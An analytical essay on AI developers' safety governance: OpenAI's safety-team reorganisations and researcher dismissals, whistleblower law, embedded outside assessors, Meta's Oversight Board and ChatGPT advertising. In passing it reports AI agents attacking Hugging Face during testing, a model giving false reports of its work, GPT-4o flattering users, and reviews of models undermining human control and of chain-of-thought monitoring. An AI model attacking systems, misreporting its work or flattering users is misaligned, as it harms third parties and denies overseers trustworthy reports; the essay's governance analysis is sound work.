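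Leike and Sutskever announced their departures within hours of each other that month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, which had reportedly fired two of them. Only three of the ten people who had contributed to the team's announcement of a grant programme the previous December still worked at the company, not counting administrative and communications staff.

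Outsiders can't calculate how far OpenAI fell short without figures for what the team used. But Leike evidently had no way to enforce the promise, since the leaders who made it also decided on his requests. A company that wanted to protect its safety team's budget could define the team's share by current capacity, report to the board every quarter how much the team uses, and require the board's consent to any shortfall.

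### Reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within days of the team leaders' departure and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Some members moved to several other teams, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. In October 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led that team, left partly because he wanted to publish more freely.

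In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. The company called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. In July it placed its safety teams under its research leadership, and its head of safety resigned.

OpenAI disputes reports that it later closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Some coverage, including the summary collected by the OECD, treated the closure as fact. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, divided its work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a share listing. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research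 leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree on who does the work but differ over whether several specialists under one manager still form a team. That question matters less than whether anyone has the time and authority to consider the dangers in combination. For example, a model that can break into a laboratory's computers and interpret the biology it finds there may be more dangerous than either a cybersecurity specialist or a biologist would conclude alone.

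OpenAI justified most of these changes with the usual argument for integrating safety staff with the people who build the models. The company could still be cautious after the July reorganisation, as it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But each change removed a team with its own leader or brought safety staff closer to the people whose models they assess, and none gave safety staff a reporting line to the board. Research leaders don't sell products, but the company presumably judges them largely by how capable its models are.

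Frequent reorganisation also does harm, whatever the new structure. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These employees had few formal powers, so they relied on knowing which engineers would listen and what each product team was planning. A reorganisation could suddenly make that knowledge useless. They also found it hard to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and hard to express ethical problems in the numbers managers used to measure success. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this measurement problem.

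The interviewees said that raising a problem was a personal risk, because they often had to persuade product teams that weren't required to listen. The risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Interviews like these can show how such pressure works but not how common it is, and people who had found the work easy may have been less interested in talking about it. In 2023, these staff mostly dealt with problems such as unfair treatment of users. Their experience may not carry over to people who test models for biological weapons risks, because managers have more reason to fear ignoring those warnings.

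A more recent but cruder sign of staff opinion is a July 2026 letter that asked the American government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, one signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading developers. Unlike answers to an anonymous survey, the signatures are visible to colleagues and managers. The employees who did not sign will include some who disagreed, some who were afraid and some who never saw the letter.

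### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

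Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the working notes that some models write before they answer. The paper argued that developers should preserve these notes because people can read them to see how a model reached a decision. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs for models that would reason longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI, wrote a similar one and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending him a copy.

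Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit assessor that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September the technology publication The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. About a week later, managers called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

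OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what they had described in public and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said they had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside assessor.

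The researchers say they received no written explanation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers had blamed how he communicated with METR but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal even less clear.

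OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, and the researchers have no document showing that their views were the real reason. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

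The company's dismissal of three outspoken people at once is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. The staff who argue hardest for outside scrutiny also talk most to outsiders, so even an honest leak investigation would start with them. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could also expect such an investigation to find something, since people who work with outsiders every day will probably break some rule about outside contact. The public evidence is consistent with both an honest investigation and retaliation.

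An independent body could have reviewed the evidence confidentially. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already has access to OpenAI's secrets, and the researchers addressed their letter to it, among others. But no published rule required OpenAI to get the committee's consent to dismiss them. If one had, outsiders would now know that at least one group not employed by the company had found the reasons sufficient.

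The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with external organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed. As thezvi pointed out, they would have said this whether or not they meant it, so only actions that required giving something up could reassure the remaining staff. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three feared that their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Korbak later said that former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but staff who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names.

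METR has since hired Greenblatt. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member, after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes OpenAI fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board.

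### Departures from Google and Anthropic

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics research. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that she and her colleagues had given reviewers only a day to read it.

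Gebru replied that she would leave at a later date unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected. Google immediately accepted what it called her resignation and cited an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. She says Google fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

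The argument over whether Gebru had resigned drew attention away from whether management should have stopped her work, as similar arguments did in the cases of Harold Evans at The Times and Marcus Brauchli at the Wall Street Journal. The charge against Mitchell resembles OpenAI's charge against its three researchers. Rules on confidential information are reasonable, and nearly every technology company has them, but managers can also use them as a respectable reason to dismiss almost anyone who collects evidence against the company.

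Mrinank Sharma, who had led a research team on safeguards, left Anthropic in February 2026 and published a letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had often seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. But he didn't name any decision he objected to, and said he hoped to study poetry. His letter is evidence that a senior member of Anthropic's safety staff felt pressure to set aside what mattered, but outsiders can't tell where the pressure came from or whether it changed a release.

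Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, shortly after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His complaint was mainly about the industry, while Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February over the company's advertising plans.

Counting such departures is a poor way to compare companies, because it doesn't measure how many people management overruled. Suppose one company overrules 40 safety staff in a year and two resign, while another overrules 10 and five resign. The second company loses more people, although the first overruled four times as many. Real companies are likely to differ in similar ways. Staff may stay because their shares have not yet vested, because they think they can do more good inside, or because they have stopped raising objections. A company that hires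 people with strong convictions may also lose more of them over smaller disagreements.

### Legal protection for employees who speak out

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up his claim to equity that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from the agreement.

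The threat could work even if the company never carried it out, because nobody could be sure it would not. It also distorted what outsiders knew about OpenAI's earlier releases, because people who had seen problems and wanted to keep their shares had to stay silent. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

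California's SB 53 now bars large developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, or from using contracts to silence them. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the law. The act protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

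Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on it, and brief their directors every quarter. In court, an employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because they can rarely prove what a manager was thinking.

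The case of the three OpenAI researchers shows the law's limits. Talking to METR would not be a protected report, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might be protected if the executive had authority over him. But he would have to show that he was warning of a specific and substantial danger, and a general concern about future designs may be too vague. A dismissed employee might have a stronger claim under California's older whistleblower laws, which protect reports of other legal violations.

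The public will probably learn of few uses of SB 53's protections, because reports are confidential and an anonymous channel works best when outsiders don't hear about them. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports he receives, which should provide the first count. A low count could mean that developers behave well or that staff don't trust the system. In August 2026, the European Union began protecting people who report violations of the AI Act.

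### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors depend on a company for access but not for a salary or a career. For years, their access to developers' models was mostly informal. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had tried informal testing procedures with METR and given it some non-public access and free computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed assessors inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access".

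Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

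METR is the only organisation with this level of access in Anthropic's three-tier system. Assessors at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, which sells services based on Anthropic's models, so outsiders may reasonably ask how strictly it applies this rule.

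METR's first reports after the announcement showed how much redactions can matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. For this report it could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one described in its October announcement, though the work may have begun under older terms.

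On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the section of the company's August risk report on the danger of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor under the company's control would be very unlikely to have published this. Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, but they know that something is missing and why.

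OpenAI had first let METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, and two more visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Even so, this brief investigation revealed the scale of the attack.

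The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November allow much longer visits but cover narrow subjects. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | No prior approval; redactions of a few kinds of information |
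| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Selected versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions of confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and approved employees | Redactions; claims based on staff conversations need confirmation |
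| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stressed Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. thezvi quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule is a sensible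 protection against gossip, but it gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have told Apollo.

Most critics objected to the restrictions on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This matters little for routine questions, but an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning would have to let the company know first, only weeks after it dismissed colleagues over their contacts with outsiders.

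Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR studied a narrower subject than it had proposed. The three dismissed researchers accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

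OpenAI has good reasons for some caution. Records that reveal a model's dangers can also help a competitor copy it, and assessors can be targets for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and probed its systems in 2026, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But security doesn't explain every restriction. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, even though checking this would require access to fewer technical secrets than studying its largest training run.

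According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. This may matter more than the access, because it gives the committee evidence from outside the company, including results on internal models that the public will not see. However, the arrangement covers only one six-week review, and the committee would need something similar for every important release.

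### Who pays the assessors

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. It relies on donations, so it can publish an unwelcome finding without losing a customer. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for a research nonprofit.

Transluce is also working without a fee, though OpenAI will supply computing power, devices and office space. This support is hard to avoid, because the tests have to run on OpenAI's own systems, and it gives the assessors no personal gain. Goodfire's position is more awkward. It is a commercial company whose work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

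Donations have their own drawback, since donors can have opinions about AI or shares in a developer. A public list of large donors and their holdings would let readers judge these interests. Donations are also an unreliable way to fund work that every major developer may soon need several times a year. A levy on developers, paid into a central fund that assigns the assessors, would be more dependable and similar to the system that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

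Outside assessors depend on the developer for access, whoever funds them. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors have a legal right to be there. An AI developer can let an agreement lapse after a critical report and say that it wants to work with someone else. Assessors would be better protected by multi-year contracts that management could end early only with the consent of an independent body, such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

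## Newspaper-style firewalls in technology companies

Two technology companies have made promises that resemble a newspaper's promise to its editors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside board overrule it on individual posts. OpenAI says that the advertisements in ChatGPT don't influence the answers. Each promise commits the company to keep its commercial interests out of certain judgements, but neither covers the release of a dangerous model.

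### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when Facebook's reputation was very poor. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users, and critics partly blamed Facebook for the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board's 20 members judge whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. They apply international human rights law as well as the company's own rules, so they can criticise a rule even if Meta followed it correctly.

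The Board's orders on individual posts are binding. Its policy recommendations are not, but Meta has to answer them within 60 days, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and member of the Board, said that Meta had obeyed every order in more than 200 decisions. Kate Klonick, who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, pointed out that many of these cases were plain mistakes that Meta was happy to correct.

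A better test came when the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had decided to leave the video up, a position Yoshino thought was arguable. The Board's members feared that Hun Sen would respond to the order by banning Facebook or shutting down the country's internet. Meta removed the video anyway, so it obeyed the Board in at least one case where doing so could have hurt its business.

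The effect of the recommendations is harder to judge. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 of them since 2021 and reported that 74 per cent were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. The Board changed nothing in the last of these cases, and work in progress may never be finished. An appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, of which the company classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as needing no further updates. The list probably omits recommendations that Meta completed earlier, so it doesn't contradict the Board's figure, but it shows how much that figure can depend on unfinished work.

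Even a recommendation that Meta has adopted may not solve the problem. Yoshino's main example of the Board's influence is that Meta now labels manipulated media. In September 2026 the Board ruled on a fake video of a Scottish politician talking about refugees. According to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), Meta had not labelled the video as AI-generated because the uploader had not disclosed how they made it. Meta had also left it up, on the grounds that no trusted partner had flagged it and that it did not directly interfere with an election or vote. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and called the company's rules on AI-generated content fundamentally inadequate.

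Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already paid in, but it doesn't have to keep paying. It committed $130 million at the launch in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026, unnamed sources told the technology newsletter Platformer that Meta had cut the funding significantly, might end it after 2028 and was sending the Board fewer cases (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). In May the Board's co-chair announced additional money to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The Board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 commitment. The trust therefore protects members from immediate punishment for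 an unwelcome decision, but they know that Meta will decide whether the Board still exists in 2029.

The largest gap in the Board's authority became obvious in January 2025, when Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He said the company's earlier efforts had led to "too much censorship". According to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, many people saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Meta did not need the Board's consent, and the Board could only complain in April that the company had acted "hastily". Later in 2025 the Board accepted a request for advice on expanding Community Notes, the user-comment system that replaced the fact-checkers, to other countries (Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

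Meta has given up the right to decide what happens to a particular post but still writes the rules. A newspaper owner who lets editors choose their stories but sets the editorial line keeps a similar power. At an AI developer, a board that could only enforce the frontier safety framework would have the same weakness, because management could rewrite the framework before a difficult release.

### The proposal to copy the Board

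In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Board's members, called for AI developers to set up similar bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. Their funding should be irrevocable, and the company should have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. The company should also not be able to change the bodies' standards for its own convenience, which would partly close the gap that Meta used in 2025.

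Yoshino and Lemos credited Anthropic with doing more than many of its competitors, but criticised its Long-Term Benefit Trust for its secret governing agreement and its trustees' short, one-year terms. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which is more power than Meta's Board has over policy, but it does not publish reasoned decisions.

The Oversight Board has also tried to interest AI developers directly. In July 2026 it tested ten AI models from the outside and concluded that they might be restricting free expression, according to Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). No AI company had publicly accepted the Board's help by then. In October the Board addressed an open letter to developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

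Critics doubt that this approach would work for AI developers. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who questioned Yoshino along with Klonick, argued that a post urging people to kill themselves is easy to judge, while few people have the expertise, time and resources to judge the effects of a powerful new AI agent. He also asked how one board could keep up with so much activity. Scale is probably less of a problem for releases than for posts, because a developer launches only a handful of major models a year. Timing is a more serious problem. The Board usually rules on posts that are already public, which Meta can then restore or delete. A board that reviewed releases would have at most a few weeks to decide before launch, and no one could recall a model once it had been copied.

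Frazier also warned of "governance theater", in which a company gains credibility from a body that changes little. Yoshino had the same worry when he joined, and said he had not wanted to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He has seen no evidence that the Board delayed regulation, and noted that the European Union went ahead with its Digital Services Act. That is a reasonable answer about Europe, but nobody can know which laws other governments might have passed without the Board.

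Other social media companies' experience suggests that developers won't adopt the idea by themselves. People at TikTok and YouTube told Klonick that they had considered boards of their own but, unlike Meta, weren't losing their reputations. Yoshino approached other companies about joining Meta's Board, but they refused because they didn't want to strengthen a competitor's project and could read the Board's published opinions for free. If he were starting again, he would have many companies pay for the Board.

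He also predicted that AI developers would act only after a large crisis. Events since then partly support him, because OpenAI reached agreements with outside assessors after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose assessors who can report on its models rather than a public board that can overrule its management.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for logged-in American adults on the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort" two years earlier (Tangermann, *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*). When he announced the plan, he promised OpenAI would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

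OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) describes how ChatGPT separates answers from advertisements. ChatGPT writes an answer that OpenAI says it optimises only for helpfulness. A matching system then looks for a suitable advertisement, using the topic of the conversation, the user's earlier chats and their past reactions to advertisements. Someone asking for recipes might see an offer from a grocery service. OpenAI labels the advertisement as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI does not show advertisements to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics.

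The conversation therefore affects the advertisement, but OpenAI promises no influence in the other direction. Altman's pledge clearly forbids selling recommendations, but its implications for training decisions are less clear. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two versions of a model, and one encourages people to talk longer and ask about products more often. That version would bring in more advertising revenue even though no advertiser had paid for an answer. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that a model can learn to please users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's announcement does not name anyone independent of the advertising business who has the authority to decide between such versions.

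Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she said she feared that advertising based on what users had told ChatGPT could manipulate them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Users had told it about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She accepted that models are expensive and that advertising is not wrong in itself.

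She also did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises (The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*), and compared them to Facebook's early promise to give users control over their data. She was predicting what a company will do once it depends on advertising, and Altman's change of mind gives her prediction some support. The test had only just started, so her resignation isn't evidence that OpenAI had broken its word. The ban on advertisements beside sensitive conversations addresses only part of her concern, because OpenAI uses past chats to choose advertisements and did not say in its announcement whether it excludes the sensitive ones.

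In March 2026 OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. It then planned to expand the test to eight more countries. These results show that users tolerated the advertisements, but not that the answers were independent of them, because a user who receives a slightly slanted recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Fastline Marketing Group's *Understanding the difference between a policy commitment and a technical guarantee* argued that outsiders can't verify the promise of independence because there is no public audit or third-party review.

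Anyone can check the labels, and researchers could put the same questions to ChatGPT from accounts with and without advertising. If it recommended a brand in 20 per cent of answers on accounts without advertising and 23 per cent on accounts with it, the researchers would need about 3,000 answers from each kind of account to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to make sure that both kinds of account used the same model, since paying customers may get a better one. Even a perfect comparison would miss any bias introduced in training, because both groups would receive the same biased answers. To rule that out, an auditor would need OpenAI's records of why it chose one version of a model over another.

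Anthropic has kept its assistant, Claude, free of advertising, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*. This policy is much easier to check than OpenAI's, because a single advertisement would break it. It also removes pressure from advertisers, though Anthropic still has to please subscribers and business customers. However, without advertising, fewer people may be able to use a good model for free, which is OpenAI's main argument for running ads.

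### What differs between newsrooms and AI developers

Readers can see what a newspaper prints each day but not the stories it drops, though a rival may print those. Meta's decisions are also fairly visible. In October 2026 it wrongly removed activists' accounts shortly before their "No Kings" protests against Trump, and its systems restricted accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. People noticed immediately, and the Oversight Board publicly criticised the company within days (The National, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). Meta apologised for removing the activists' accounts.

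If an AI developer's management ignores a warning about biological weapons, customers see only an ordinary launch. This makes a firewall harder to enforce, because the people it protects don't know when to complain. It also makes publishing reviewers' conclusions more valuable than it would be at a newspaper. Even when outsiders can see the effects of a decision, they can't always tell why it was made. Meta blamed a technical error for removing the activists' accounts, while critics suspected suppression, and outsiders could not tell from the missing accounts alone who was right.

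Outsiders can often check a news story later against documents, witnesses or other reports. They can also check some of an AI developer's judgements after a model is released. Users discovered the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and the Oversight Board tested ten models for restrictions on speech without special access. Judgements about the risk of rare disasters are harder to check. Suppose one developer's careless reviewers approve models that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful rival's models each have a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten releases, the careless developer has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with about 99 per cent for the careful one. A firewall is much harder to defend when years of good results look almost the same with or without it.

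A company can also make its work harder to check by choosing what to count. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how effective its election work was. By October 2026 Meta was still citing figures such as the number of accounts it had removed, according to Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026). An AI developer could report how many tests it ran but not how often outside testers found something its staff had missed.

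Journalists also have professional norms that don't come from their employer. The journalists who protested against the Los Angeles Times's deal with the Staples Center didn't need a company policy to know it was wrong. AI safety staff have no equally settled idea of what counts as misconduct. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a week of testing is enough, and neither can point to a professional rule. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* proposes an oath for people who work on AI. The oath stresses judgement under uncertainty and with limited information. An oath could help staff recognise a shared duty, but it would need much more specific rules before a reviewer could use it to refuse an order.

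Safety researchers have scarce skills and can move to rival developers, governments or nonprofits such as METR. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear criticism from their own staff because it makes talented people harder to hire and keep. This makes a firewall easier to maintain than at a local newspaper whose reporters have nowhere else to go. Researchers have less bargaining power if they hold valuable unvested shares or if a former employer has accused them of leaking secrets.

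Bad decisions at newspapers and AI developers also harm different people. A newspaper that hides a story mainly hurts its readers, who can cancel their subscriptions, as many Washington Post readers did in 2024. An AI developer can hurt people who have never bought its product. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by agents that OpenAI was only testing. Victims who aren't customers have no subscription to cancel, so a developer has less commercial reason to protect reviewers who speak for them. They can sue or turn to the government, and large harms to people outside the customer base may eventually make a legally required firewall more likely than a voluntary one. But courts usually act too late to do a reviewer's job, which is to object before the damage happens.

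Readers buy a newspaper partly because they trust its judgement, and some safety work makes an AI developer's products more valuable in the same way. Businesses don't want an agent that gives false reports of its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also presents the independence of ChatGPT's answers as part of the product's value. According to Klonick, the Oversight Board won over senior people at Meta who had tried to stop it, partly because it did difficult thinking for the company's policy staff.

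Customers value honest, dependable models much more than protection against dangers they will never encounter. Few would notice if ChatGPT became better at refusing to help with a biological weapon, but many would notice if the new filter also blocked a student's chemistry homework. A developer can therefore often rely on its sales staff to demand honesty and dependability. It needs a firewall more for decisions about the filter, because the same staff will pass on hundreds of complaints about blocked homework and none about attacks the filter prevented.
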